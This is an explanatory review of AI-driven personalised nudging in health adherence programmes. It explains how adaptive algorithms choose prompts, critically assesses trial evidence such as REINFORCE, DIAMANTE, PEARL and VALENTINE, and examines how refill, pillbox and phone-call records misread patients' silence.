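# AI-driven personalised nudging in health adherence programmes: safety and autonomy risks

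## How an adaptive health nudging system works

An adaptive health nudging system is software that decides when to contact a patient, what to say and sometimes what reward or human help to offer. It adjusts these decisions as it receives data about the patient. Health services, insurers, drug companies, app makers and charities use such systems to keep people taking medicines, exercising or attending rehabilitation between appointments. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, trace the systems' learning algorithms from adaptive clinical trials through advertising and online shopping to health apps.

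Adherence is the extent to which a patient follows the treatment agreed with a clinician, such as taking a medicine or completing exercises. For pills, programmes often use pharmacy refills to estimate it as the proportion of days covered, which is the share of days on which the patient had medicine available. This does not show whether the patient took the medicine. A nudge is a change in how a programme presents a choice, meant to steer behaviour without removing options or greatly changing their cost. For example, a noon message suggesting a ten-minute walk is a nudge. A large payment for walking changes the cost, so it is not a nudge, although the same software may deliver both. A prompt is a single message, notification or call.

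The simplest programme sends the same reminder at eight every morning. A slightly more elaborate one is tailored to the answers patients give at enrolment. In *A cardiac-rehab home-based mHealth program to improve physical activity*, a researcher and each patient set goals at the start based on the patient's preferences and physical limits, and the researcher turned those goals into a home training plan with automated reminders.

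A just-in-time adaptive intervention uses current data about a person to decide whether, when and how to offer support. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) gives the principle as the "right type of support, at the right time, in the right amount". Such a programme can follow fixed rules, without learning from the data. For example, the trial protocol *Patient-Centered Risk Prediction, Prevention, and Intervention Platform (TIMELY)* describes a platform for coronary patients that suggests outdoor exercise when the weather is good and mentions a park when the phone's location shows one nearby.

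A system that keeps learning revises its rule for sending nudges. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, call an algorithm "online" if it keeps re-estimating its model while patients use it, and "offline" if it learned from old data and stays fixed. LowSalt4Life 2, the trial that Gonzalez and colleagues describe, uses both a preset rule and a learned one. It enrols people with high blood pressure, whose phones detect when they arrive at a grocery store or restaurant. For the first two months, the app has an 80% chance of sending a notification at each arrival. After that, half of the group moves to an algorithm that learns the circumstances in which each person tends to open the app.

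### One patient, one Monday

Ruth is an invented patient, aged 62, who had a heart attack nine weeks ago. All the figures about her are also invented, but her nudging system follows a published design from *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The design is for ADAPT, a trial in 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. About half of them will get the learning algorithm for 36 weeks.

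At half past seven, Ruth's wristband uploads its data from the weekend. Sunday is blank because she left the band on its charger. She has also answered the weekly survey on how being active feels to her. This week the trial sent the short version, which has three questions instead of twelve.

The software uses these pieces to estimate her state, a summary of everything about her that should affect its next decision. It has to infer how she feels about exercise and how useful she finds the app, because it can't observe either directly. For her feelings about exercise, it keeps both a best guess and a margin of uncertainty, which is wide after a three-question survey. The rest of the state consists of her recent steps, pages viewed in the app, days wearing the band and surveys completed.

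At nine, the system reaches a decision point, when it chooses whether to act and which action to take. ADAPT has two decision points a day from Monday to Saturday. If Ruth has switched suggestions off, the system cannot send one. Other systems check availability differently. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reports that the first trial of HeartSteps, a walking app, withheld a suggestion when sensors showed that the person was already walking.

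Because Ruth is available, the system applies its policy, the rule that turns what it knows about a patient into an action or a probability of each action. ADAPT's algorithm keeps many slightly different estimates of how much better or worse it is to send a prompt than to send nothing. The share of estimates in which sending is better becomes the probability of sending a prompt. The designers keep this probability between 10% and 90% so that the algorithm never stops trying both actions. If sending is better in 64 of 100 estimates, the software makes a random draw with a 64% chance of sending a prompt. If it is better in 97, the chance is 90%.

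The draw comes out as "send". Ruth reads the suggestion and goes for a walk at twenty to ten. The software records her steps and app use for four hours after the decision, but it has no record of the phone call in which her daughter proposed the same walk. At four o'clock the system draws again, this time with a 35% probability of sending a suggestion, and the result is not to send one.

At four o'clock, the state already included her morning steps, but the policy was still the one from the week before. The software updates the policy on Monday night, after the survey window closes, when it matches last week's twelve decisions to the survey result that followed them. Today's walk can't affect the policy until the next Monday. If an update fails its checks, a preset fallback procedure keeps the last version that passed.

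Other systems run on different schedules. In LowSalt4Life 2, the algorithm looks at the 30 minutes after each arrival, the designers expected two to four arrivals a week, and the policy changes only every two months, partly because each update costs money to compute. The structure is the same, though. Ghosh and colleagues divide such an algorithm into a part that updates the estimates and a part that makes the decisions. The rest of the system includes the sensors and surveys, the app the patient sees, the servers that schedule everything and, in some cases, separate monitoring software. Each prompt influences what the patient does next, and therefore the data from which the algorithm learns, so a small error can reinforce itself.

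### The next half hour and the next ten years

Ruth is in cardiac rehabilitation because it improves physical capacity and quality of life and reduces illness and death. These benefits take months or years to appear, so an algorithm that waited for them would learn too late to help her. Designers therefore give it a goal that can be measured sooner, such as whether she walks at twenty to ten.

Methods papers call the near-term result the proximal outcome and the final result the distal outcome. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* gives the example of a programme for smokers. The proximal outcome is whether the person used a self-control strategy in the past hour, and the distal outcome is seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12. The programme's designers expect using these strategies to lead to not smoking.

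The algorithm is designed to maximise a number called the reward, which need not be a health measure. In HeartSteps, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the reward may depend on later steps, how people feel about activity or their engagement with the app. In LowSalt4Life 2, it is whether the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues chose this because no sensor can detect when a shopper chooses a low-salt product, and they judged repeated questions too tiresome for participants. Opening the app is a proxy outcome, an easily measured substitute for the health result that matters. The link between the two is indirect. The person must open the app, choose less salty food because of it and do so often enough to lower total salt intake, and their blood pressure must then respond.

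Any step in such a chain can fail. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a four-week trial of Bloom, an exercise app with a language-model coach. People with the coach spent five times as long in the app as people without it, but the two groups were about equally active. If an algorithm's reward had been time in the app, this result would have counted as a large success. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds that rewards in this field are commonly short-term behavioural proxies and treats their effect on lasting health as a separate question.

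### What a micro-randomised trial measures

Ruth walked after a prompt, but she might have walked anyway, and it is impossible to tell from her records whether the prompt made a difference. The problem is worse if the software sends prompts mostly when people are likely to walk, because walks will then follow prompts even if the prompts have no effect.

A micro-randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly deciding, at every decision point, whether to send each participant a prompt. An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person only once, to the programme or to a comparison group. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* calculates that one daily medication reminder gives more than 100 randomisations per person in four months.

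The VALENTINE trial used this method with cardiac rehabilitation patients at two Michigan health systems. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 70,552 randomisations in 108 people over six months. Each participant picked four times of day, and at each of these decision points the software had a 25% chance of sending a text to their watch and phone, or about one text a day. The investigators compared the steps people took in the hour after a decision point with and without a text. They counted only decision points when the person was available, meaning that the watch had recorded a heartbeat in the previous half hour, which was true 76% of the time.

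The resulting figure is the average effect of sending one prompt, rather than none, on behaviour soon afterwards. The same data can show whether this effect differs between mornings and evenings or between men and women, and whether it weakens as prompts are repeated, which is called habituation. The protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a planned test for habituation that will randomise three kinds of reminder at every mealtime, measure whether the person logs a meal within two hours and check for a decline over the study.

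A micro-randomised trial alone cannot show whether patients end up healthier. Every participant is prompted at some times and not at others, so there is no untreated group to compare at six months. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a protocol for heart patients, has this limitation. It randomises messages to measure steps over the next 180 minutes, but has no control group for the change in resting heart rate. VALENTINE avoided this problem by nesting its micro-randomised trial inside an ordinary one, in which a control group also wore watches and attended rehabilitation. The measured effect also depends on the prompting schedule, so a prompt that works once a day may not work five times a day.

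Learning systems also randomise prompts. In its first week, ADAPT will have a 50% chance of sending a prompt at each decision. Later, that probability will stay between 10% and 90%. Because every decision still involves some chance and the software records the probabilities, researchers can still estimate the prompts' effects.

### Who writes the message

VALENTINE drew on 284 activity texts, few enough for a clinician to read them all before any were sent to patients. Some programmes now use language models to write messages and hold whole conversations with patients, so the number of possible messages is no longer limited in this way. A separate algorithm may still decide whether to act or which approach to take.

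Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, built one such division of labour and tested it for four weeks on 54 people, mostly university students. Participants chose the time of day for their messages. A contextual bandit chose one of four persuasion techniques, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or comparing the person with others. This type of learning algorithm picks an action based on the current situation and updates its estimates from the reward, without planning for later effects. Here the reward was a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5. A language model then wrote a message using the chosen technique and the person's own note about the day. On other days, the same people received either fixed templates or messages for which the language model also chose the technique. They rated the language model's messages as more helpful than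 the templates, but using the bandit to choose the technique did not raise the ratings further. When the language model chose the technique, it relied heavily on a single one.

The split matters for oversight because an auditor can look up the probability of a bandit's choice, but nobody can fully trace why a language model picked one technique or phrase over another. In cardiac rehabilitation, Haag and colleagues went further and had language models issue the just-in-time support itself. *Graphing the Everyday* describes the experiment as showing both promise and brittleness.

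### Who runs these systems, and why

Health services want the gains of treatment to last after supervised care ends. Patients' physical activity often falls after cardiac rehabilitation, and Michigan Medicine and its partner hospital system ran the VALENTINE study to see whether a watch and an app could extend the benefit.

Insurers want lower claims, and the plainest case is Vitality AI, which the South African insurer Discovery launched with Google in November 2025. TechCentral quoted Discovery's chief executive, Adrian Gore, at the launch: "When our members thrive, we're more profitable." *Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than 210,000 people had received a personalised health action from the system by September 2026. By then, Vitality was pitching it to US employers as a way to reduce claims costs. The system's data cover more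 than 2,800 attributes, and Google Cloud's *Vitality and Google Partner to Bring AI Powered Health Solutions to Millions* (2025) lists among them the "propensity for incentives", roughly how readily a person responds to a reward.

A drug company earns money each time a patient refills a prescription. Its interest matches the patient's while the drug is helping, but conflicts with it when the patient would be better off stopping. In *Redesigning Pharma Adherence Around Patient Behavioral Signals and AI-Native MCP Rails*, Jackson (2026) argues for basing support on the signals patients give before they stop treatment. This is a commercial strategist's proposal, and it is weaker evidence of current practice than the other examples here.

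App makers need people to keep using the product, and usually need users' data too. Twin Health, a company that treats metabolic disease, uses one model to predict how a patient's blood sugar and weight will respond to food, sleep, activity and medication, and another to adjust how the app presents its guidance. Mills (2026) reports in *Doctor visits leave blind spots. AI is filling them in* that clinicians make the clinical decisions.

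Charities tend to have too few staff to contact everyone they serve. The Indian charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and has used an algorithm called SAHELI to choose which of them get a call from a health worker.

### Where harm can enter

- The reading of the patient, when the software takes missing data for refusal or for good health.
- The reward, when the algorithm raises app use or refills and leaves health where it was.
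- The number of prompts, as habituation sets in and the burden on the patient (effort, attention, annoyance) grows.
- The choice of who gets human help when there is too little for everyone.
- The offer of money, to patients or to the programme itself.
- The content of a prompt, which may be unsafe for this patient's condition.
- The software, when a fault or a failed update goes unnoticed.
- The influence itself, when patients have not agreed to it or cannot tell how it works on them.

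## What trials show about benefit

How much these risks matter depends on how much good the programmes do. Randomised trials are the best guide to that, but what a trial measures depends on its comparison group. A trial that compares an algorithm's messages with no messages measures the effect of messaging. To learn whether the algorithm's choices matter, researchers have to compare its messages with ones chosen by a fixed rule or at random, and few trials do this.

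### Fixed reminders

A fixed reminder is cheap and easy to check, so a learning system should have to outperform it. The largest year-long test of such reminders covered here is the Nudge trial, which Ho, Glorioso and colleagues ran at three health systems in Colorado and reported in *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence* (2024). They used pharmacy records to find adults whose supply of a medicine for high blood pressure, diabetes or a similar condition had run out at least seven days earlier, and randomised 9,501 of them to four groups. One group got usual care without texts. Whenever a refill was late, the other three got up to five texts over ten days: a plain reminder, a reminder built on persuasion techniques from behavioural science, or the second reminder plus a chatbot with preset questions about what was getting in the way.

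Over the first three months, the proportion of days covered was about 5 percentage points higher with texts than without. Over 12 months the difference was 2.0 to 2.3 points, with the text groups covered on 62% to 63% of days and the usual-care group on 60.6%. Making three comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, so the investigators set a stricter significance threshold than usual for each, and none of the 12-month differences met it. They added the three-month analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the planned 12-month analysis. The texts did not reduce emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

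A gain of five percentage points over three months is four or five extra days with medicine in the house, and two points over a year is seven or eight, so most of the extra supply came early. The texts brought the first late refill forward, from a median of 15 days after enrolment to 9 or 10, and had little effect after that. The trial was also large enough to rule out a big effect. Ho and colleagues calculated that 476 patients would be enough to detect a gain of 10 points, and with 9,501 patients the data are hard to reconcile with a 12-month gain above about 4 points.

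The plain reminder did as well as the other two texts, which is reason to doubt that cleverer wording makes the difference. However, all three texts were fixed and went out only after a refill was late. Some patients in the usual-care group may also have had reminders from their own pharmacies, which would have narrowed the gap between them and the patients who were sent the texts.

ADHERE-ASCVD, a trial that the cardiologist Ankeet Bhatt and colleagues published in JAMA in August 2026, covered a much shorter period. The participants were 20,604 Kaiser Permanente members in northern California who had diabetes or fatty deposits in their arteries, according to the health system's *Digital reminders increase statin prescription refills* (2026). All of them had filled their prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, less than 80% of the time in the previous year. HCPLive's *ADHERE-ASCVD*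 (2026) reports that, on average, they had last filled one almost seven months before. Everyone got the pharmacy's standard communication, and three of the four groups also got a text, a secure message through the patient portal or an ordinary email.

Within 14 days, 14.4% of the people who got an extra message had refilled their statin, against 12.0% of the others. The investigators then randomised those who had not refilled again, this time to test another message and a different channel. Another message raised refills over the next two weeks from 10.4% to 13.0%, while switching channels made no clear difference. After 28 days, 24.9% of people sent extra messages had refilled, against 21.2% of those who were not, so the health system had to contact about 27 people for each additional refill. That is a reasonable return when messages cost almost nothing, but about three quarters of the group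 still had no statin.

In an editorial published with the trial, the cardiologist Luke Laffin called the improvement modest (American College of Cardiology, *ADHERE-ASCVD, EMAIL-HF, Remote Exercise SWEDEHEART, VIRTUES ICD Showcase Digital Solutions*, 2026). He also doubted, in a passage quoted by Epocrates, that any low-intensity outreach can produce lasting improvement in the many high-risk patients who remain non-adherent. A four-week result can't show whether such outreach has a lasting effect, and the gain in the Nudge trial was also clearest at the beginning.

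Messages may do more when patients only have to take a single step. In EMAIL-HF, a trial presented at the same congress, a digital system identified heart failure patients who were missing a recommended type of drug and invited them to see a specialist. The number who started the drug more than doubled. But these patients also had an appointment with a doctor, and they didn't have to remember something every day for a year.

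### REINFORCE and DIAMANTE

The REINFORCE trial tested a learning algorithm designed to help people take their daily pills. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, randomised 60 people with type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled blood sugar. For six months, all participants kept their diabetes pills in electronic bottles that recorded each opening. The 29 people in the intervention group also got a daily text. The algorithm chose what to include in each text, such as positive or negative framing, a mention of loved ones, or the number of days in the past week the patient had taken the medicine. It then used the bottle data to estimate which types of content worked for each patient.

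Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. Statistical adjustment for differences between the groups at the start roughly doubled the gap to 13.6 points. This may be partly because ten people in the control group already took their pills by strong habit, compared with five in the group that got texts. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap was 1.7 to 27.1 points, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a very large one. In a trial this small, a few unusual patients can change the result substantially.

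The bigger limitation is that the 31 people in the control group got no messages. A daily text with random ingredients might have produced all, some or none of the gain, and REINFORCE had no group that received one. Lauffenburger and colleagues report that the algorithm's model explained more of the variation in adherence as the trial went on, which they interpret as the algorithm learning to send more effective messages. It could equally mean that the model got better at identifying who takes their pills. In another exploratory analysis, 16 of the 29 people did about equally well whichever kind of message they got, so the choice might have mattered only for the other 13.

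Unlike REINFORCE, DIAMANTE compared messages chosen by an algorithm with messages chosen at random. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recruited people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for a 24-week trial, some through public clinics in San Francisco and the rest online. One group got a weekly question about mood. A second group also got daily messages about walking, drawn at random from a library. A third got messages from the same library, but a contextual bandit algorithm chose the type of message and the time of day. Phones counted everyone's steps.

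In the published results, daily steps rose by 19% in the group with the algorithm, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% with the weekly question alone. These percentages come from straight lines fitted to each group's steps, and the lines have different starting points. The algorithm's group starts at 3,197 steps a day and gains 606, reaching about 3,800. The random-message group starts at 3,698 and gains 59, reaching about 3,760. The two groups were therefore walking almost the same amount after 24 weeks. The algorithm may have lifted a less active group to the level of the others, or that group may have had an unusually low start and drifted back towards normal. Chance could have produced the difference at the start, so the data can't rule out either explanation.

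DIAMANTE's results are encouraging, but the trial has other weaknesses and needs to be repeated. The investigators planned for 276 participants, recruited 195 during the pandemic and analysed 168, after excluding people with too little usable step data. The control group was missing 26 days of data on average, compared with 14 in the algorithm group. Phones count steps only while people carry them, so messages that lead people to pick up their phones could raise the count without any extra walking. The algorithm's advantage was statistically clear among the 63 clinic patients but not among the 105 people who had joined online.

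### PEARL and the people it left out

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger trial, which randomised 13,463 US users of Google's Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. The control group got no nudges, and the other three got one a day, at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., from a shared library covering six themes such as planning or the benefits of exercise. For one group, the software chose theme and time at random. For another, it followed a fixed rule based on a survey, so people who reported trouble with planning got more nudges about it. For the last group, a contextual bandit chose. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after a nudge, compared with their usual level.

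The table shows how many more steps per day the learning group gained than each other group, relative to the month before the trial. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the nudging methods had the same effect.

| Learning group compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | +296 (p = 0.0002) | +210 (p = 0.012) |
| Random nudges | +218 (p = 0.005) | +147 (p = 0.076) |
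| Survey-based nudges | +238 (p = 0.002) | +135 (p = 0.098) |

In the first month the algorithm beat every alternative. By the second, its lead over the other kinds of nudge had shrunk by a third or more and was no longer statistically significant. The second month matters more because the investigators had chosen it in advance for their main test. None of that test's four comparisons, which included the algorithm against random nudges and against survey-based nudges, reached significance. The comparison of the algorithm with no nudges was significant, but it was not one of the four. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the main result was not significant. They omit this from the abstract of the 2026 version, which the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted in August, although they concede there that "long-term retention remains a challenge".

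Random and survey-based nudges did no better than sending no nudges in either month. The survey rule failed because it sent many nudges about using the surroundings, and users complained that these assumed pavements or stairs that weren't there. People in the control group went from about 5,600 steps a day to about 6,050 in the first month without any nudges. Without that group, Google could have credited an increase of that size to its software.

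All these figures describe 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised. The analysis included only people who had walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day before the trial and had at least seven days with 500 or more steps in every month, including both months of the trial. The first requirement introduces little bias because it concerns behaviour before randomisation. But the second depends on behaviour after randomisation, which the nudges could have influenced.

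Dropout can make nudges appear to work when they have no effect. Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 50 who walk 4,000 steps a day and 50 who walk 6,000, and nudges change nobody's walking. Both groups average 5,000. If ten of the less active people in the nudged group tire of the messages and stop wearing their trackers, the average among the remaining 90 is 5,111, so the nudges appear to have added 111 steps a day. That is not far below the learning group's lead over random and survey-based nudges in the second month.

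Nobody knows whether something like this happened in PEARL, or which way it would have skewed the results. Nudges might also keep unenthusiastic people wearing the tracker, which would make the nudged groups look worse than they were. The analysis included 55% of the control group, 57% of the random group, and 59% of each of the learning and survey-based groups. Control participants withdrew more often, and Lee and colleagues think many had realised from the lack of messages which group they were in. The comparison between the learning and survey-based groups is more reliable because the same share of each was included, though the people included could still differ between the two groups.

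Even if the bias is small, the result applies only to people who kept wearing the tracker for two months. A health service would want to know what happens to everyone it enrols, especially those who drop out. The participants also differed from most patients in adherence programmes. Their average age was 42, 86% were women, and all already had a Fitbit.

### Cardiac rehabilitation

*A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation* (Golbus, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports on the VALENTINE trial as a whole, in which 220 patients had rehabilitation and a smartwatch for six months. Half of them also got text messages and an app for tracking activity and setting goals. The texts were tailored to the weather, the time and the stage of rehabilitation, but not by an algorithm that learned from patients' responses.

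The main measure was how far a patient could walk in six minutes. After six months, the change in the group with the app and texts was 31 metres better than in the control group among Apple Watch users and 7 metres worse among Fitbit users. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Daily steps did not differ clearly either. At three months, Fitbit users with the app and texts had gained 66 metres in walking distance over the control group, while Apple Watch users had gained nothing. Chance is a simpler explanation for this reversal than a real effect that switched from one brand of watch to the other.

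Atluri and colleagues found that in the first 30 days, a text raised steps over the next hour by 17% among Fitbit users and by 10% among Apple Watch users, though the Apple Watch estimate is less certain. A rough calculation shows how this can fit with a null result at six months. Someone who walks 7,000 steps over 16 waking hours averages about 440 an hour, and 17% of that is 75 steps. With about one text a day, the gain is about 1% of the day's walking, which is too little to show up in a walking test even if it had lasted.

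Such prompts may still have a moderate benefit that VALENTINE was too small to detect, since only 169 of its 220 patients completed the walking test at both the start and the end. The control group's watches may also have encouraged them to walk, and they were more active than the investigators had expected. The trial gives a health service that already hands out watches no good evidence for adding the texts. Because both groups had watches, a service deciding whether to hand them out would need evidence from a different trial.

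### An AI coach in place of a human one

Some programmes replace human staff, so they can be worth having even if patients do no better with them. Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomised 368 adults at high risk of diabetes to an automated programme or to one led by human coaches. After a year, 31.7% of the automated group and 31.9% of the coached group had met a target that combined weight loss, physical activity and blood sugar.

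This is some of the best evidence for automation in the field, because the trial lasted a year and its target was more closely related to health than app use or steps taken in an hour. The automated programme did about as well as the human-led one in this trial, which may be all a clinic with a long waiting list for coaches needs to know. However, every participant was in a programme, so the trial can't show how many would have met the target alone.

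The result also doesn't transfer automatically to other software that goes by the name of a coach, as the Bloom trial showed.

### Two minutes of walking, a million times over

Singapore's Health Promotion Board uses a system called NudgeRank to select the nudges it sends through its Healthy 365 app. Chiam, Lim and Teredesai (2024), in *NudgeRank*, compared 84,764 randomly selected users who received these nudges for 12 weeks with 84,903 users who did not, matched to the first group by age, sex and earlier activity. The nudged users averaged 3,088 steps a day and the others 2,909. The difference of about 180 steps, or 6%, is roughly two minutes of walking. The nudged users also did 3.6 more minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise a week.

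For one person this is hardly noticeable. But the system now serves more than 1.1 million people, and the same average across all of them would add almost 200 million steps a day at little cost per person. This is the usual public health argument for weak interventions, and I think it is fair. Lee and colleagues argue similarly for PEARL that 200 to 300 extra steps a day could improve health if people kept them up, particularly for those who do little exercise.

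An average increase of 180 steps could mean that everyone walked two minutes more, or that one person in ten walked 1,800 more steps while the rest ignored the app. Users opened only 13% of the nudges, which makes an even spread unlikely. Those who opened three or more walked 4,445 steps a day, against 2,491 for those who opened none, but active people may be more interested in messages about activity. The overall comparison also deserves some caution because Chiam and colleagues work for CueZen, which makes NudgeRank, and matching the groups is a weaker safeguard than randomising them. With 170,000 people, even a small imbalance between the groups can produce a statistically significant difference.

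Harm from mistakes grows with the number of users in the same way. If a nudge were dangerous for one user in 10,000 (a hypothetical rate), it would endanger 110 people in a programme with 1.1 million users. A trial the size of REINFORCE or VALENTINE would probably not include any of them.

### Does personalising add anything?

DIAMANTE and PEARL are the only trials here that compare a learning algorithm with random messages from the same library. The algorithm did better in both. DIAMANTE's result covers six months, but its baselines are doubtful, and PEARL's benefit was clear for only one month. Simpler personalisation has done worse. The survey rule in PEARL added nothing, and including the patient's name in a text made no difference in VALENTINE.

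Even PEARL's first-month results don't show that the benefit came from tailoring messages to individuals. The algorithm sent more afternoon nudges than the random group received, and more nudges on the theme users rated best. It may have gained much of its lead by learning what suits most people, in which case a designer could give everyone the same schedule without collecting personal data every day. Testing this would require a fifth group that receives whatever works best on average. Until someone runs that trial, the case for monitoring each patient in detail rests on an advantage that may not come from personalisation.

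People seem to like personalised nudges. Among respondents to PEARL's exit survey, 37% of the learning group rated the nudges' customisation and relevance favourably, compared with 27% of the random group, 25% of the survey-based group and 11% of the control group, which had received no nudges.

It is even less certain how long any advantage lasts. The learning trials ran for two to six months, while a person with high blood pressure or heart disease may need treatment for life. The Nudge trial followed people for a year, and most of the benefit came in the first three months. At 36 weeks, ADAPT will be usefully longer than the learning trials, but still short.

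Payments and calls from health workers, including the calls that SAHELI allocates, may achieve more, but they are different interventions with their own trials. Messages alone can reasonably be expected to add a few more days of medicine in the house each year, or a few minutes of walking a day for a month or two. Gains of this size can justify a cheap text that a patient is free to ignore, but constant sensing, frequent interruptions or even a small risk of unsafe advice are much harder to justify.

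## How systems misread a patient's silence

Ruth's wristband recorded nothing on Sunday because she had left it on its charger, but the software would have received the same blank day if she had been in hospital. Adherence programmes rarely monitor treatment directly. They rely on indirect signs, such as a refill or a phone call, and have to infer what happened when one is missing. The most common mistake is to confuse disengagement, a lasting drop in a patient's participation in the programme, with an end to treatment. A patient can take every pill while ignoring every message, and answering messages doesn't prove that a patient is taking any.

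### What the measures record

A refill record shows that a pharmacy dispensed a supply on a certain date. *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Zucker, 2025) measures a refill gap from the day the supply should run out to the day of the next refill. Such records can miss pills from a hospital, a leftover bottle or a pharmacy outside the database. They are also slow to show that a patient has stopped taking the medication. Someone who collects a 90-day supply of tablets and stops after three days will look fully covered for another 87 days.

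An electronic pill bottle or pillbox records when its lid is opened. In *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*, Zary, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 13 studies of such tools and described two kinds of error. The device may count a dose when a patient opens it without swallowing anything, or miss doses when a patient takes out several at once and leaves it shut for days.

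Phone calls are a cheaper signal. In 99DOTS, which India's tuberculosis programme uses widely, a paper sleeve covers each pack of pills. Pushing out a dose exposes a hidden phone number, and a free call to that number counts as a dose taken. The call shows only that someone dialled. Patients who share a phone or have no reception may take the pill and never call. Calls to patients are just as ambiguous. An unanswered call may mean that the number has changed, and SAHELI counts 30 seconds of listening as engagement, which doesn't show who was listening.

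Wearables record movement only while someone wears them. App logs record only app use, and a patient who has learned the exercises may no longer need the app. Self-reports can at least include a reason, but patients may say what they think the staff want to hear.

Some tools check more directly whether a patient has swallowed a dose. Zary and colleagues found that sensors inside the pills detected at least 95% of doses under controlled conditions. In another study, software that analysed patients' videos recognised 95% of the doses they took, but it also counted a dose in 45% of the videos in which the researchers saw none.

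### What a gap can mean

The right response to a gap depends on its cause.

| Possible cause | Response that fits |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | A reminder, perhaps at another time of day |
| Side effects | A clinician's review of the drug or dose |
| Cost, or a pharmacy that is out of stock | A cheaper drug, help with payment or another supplier |
| A hospital stay | A halt to prompts, then a check of the discharge prescription |
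| A doctor's decision to stop the drug | Removal of the drug from the programme |
| Recovery | Nothing if the course is over; otherwise an explanation of why it continues |
| A settled routine | Fewer prompts |
| Low mood | A call from a person who asks how the patient is |
| A flat battery, lost phone or broken device | A repair or replacement |
| A choice to leave the programme | One confirmation, no more messages, and a note to the clinic that monitoring has ended |

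Most programmes first respond to a patient's silence with a reminder, which helps people who forgot. A reminder doesn't help when the device has a flat battery, and it prompts a patient with side effects to keep taking the drug that is causing them. *Contextual factors influencing implementation of tuberculosis digital adherence technologies* reports that some patients thought these tools did not address their real obstacles, including side effects, alcohol use and clinics that had run out of drugs.

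Many gaps in reporting have nothing to do with whether a patient took the medicine. *Acceptability and feasibility of digital adherence technologies for drug-susceptible tuberculosis treatment supervision* found that 44% of surveyed patients had at some point taken their medicine without reporting it through the device, while only 23% said they had missed a dose. Among the 233 people with unreported doses, 62 had been unable to charge a battery, 39 had a poor network connection, 36 forgot to use the device, 29 had one that didn't work, and 2 did not want to use it.

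Sometimes silence does mean missed medicine. Nelson, Spieker and colleagues (2020), in *User Engagement Among Diverse Adults*, studied 248 people with type 2 diabetes who were asked by text each evening whether they had taken their pills. One woman said that "when I didn't want to respond, it was because I hadn't taken my medicine", and she felt guilty about it. Others in the programme asked for fewer texts because taking the pills had become a habit.

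### Checking the records against urine

Researchers have examined these errors most closely in tuberculosis, where treatment lasts for months and stopping early can lead to relapse, drug resistance and death. Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS*, visited 597 Indian patients at home, unannounced and on random days, and tested their urine for isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug that usually remains detectable for about two days. The test found it in 88% of patients, but only 66% had reported a dose by phone over the same period.

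Zary and colleagues report in their review that 99DOTS marked 201 patients as not taking their medicine, but urine tests found no drug in only 44 of them, about one in five. In total, 72 patients had no drug in their urine, and 28 of them had called in a dose anyway. The system classified 69% of patients correctly. Assuming that everyone took their pills would have been correct for 88%, but it would have found nobody who needed help.

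Health workers ring patients who haven't called and enter any doses those patients say they took. Adding these entries cut the number of flagged patients from 201 to 107, mostly by removing false alarms. But it also increased how many of the 72 non-adherent patients the system missed, from 28 to 44. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to admit missed doses to a health worker.

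Similarly, in a study of 99DOTS in Tanzania, the urine test confirmed 11 of 52 flags. Pillbox flags have sometimes been much more accurate, but this varies with the setting. In one international study of people who had tuberculosis infection but were not ill, a count of leftover pills confirmed 101 of 118 flags in the United States and only 11 of 32 in South Africa. Pill counts are a doubtful standard too. *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence* found that estimates based on pills identified just 21% of the Indian patients whose urine showed that they were not taking the drug. Zary and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for both pillboxes and phone-call sleeves.

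ASCENT, a group of trials in Ethiopia, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania and Ukraine, produced a much larger set of records than these. In *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity*, Alacapa, Tadesse and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.4 million treatment days from 9,511 patients, who used either a pillbox or labels with a code to text in. Patients sent no signal on 16% of those days. Staff later recorded a dose for 71% of the silent days, confirmed a missed dose for 2%, and left the other 27% unexplained.

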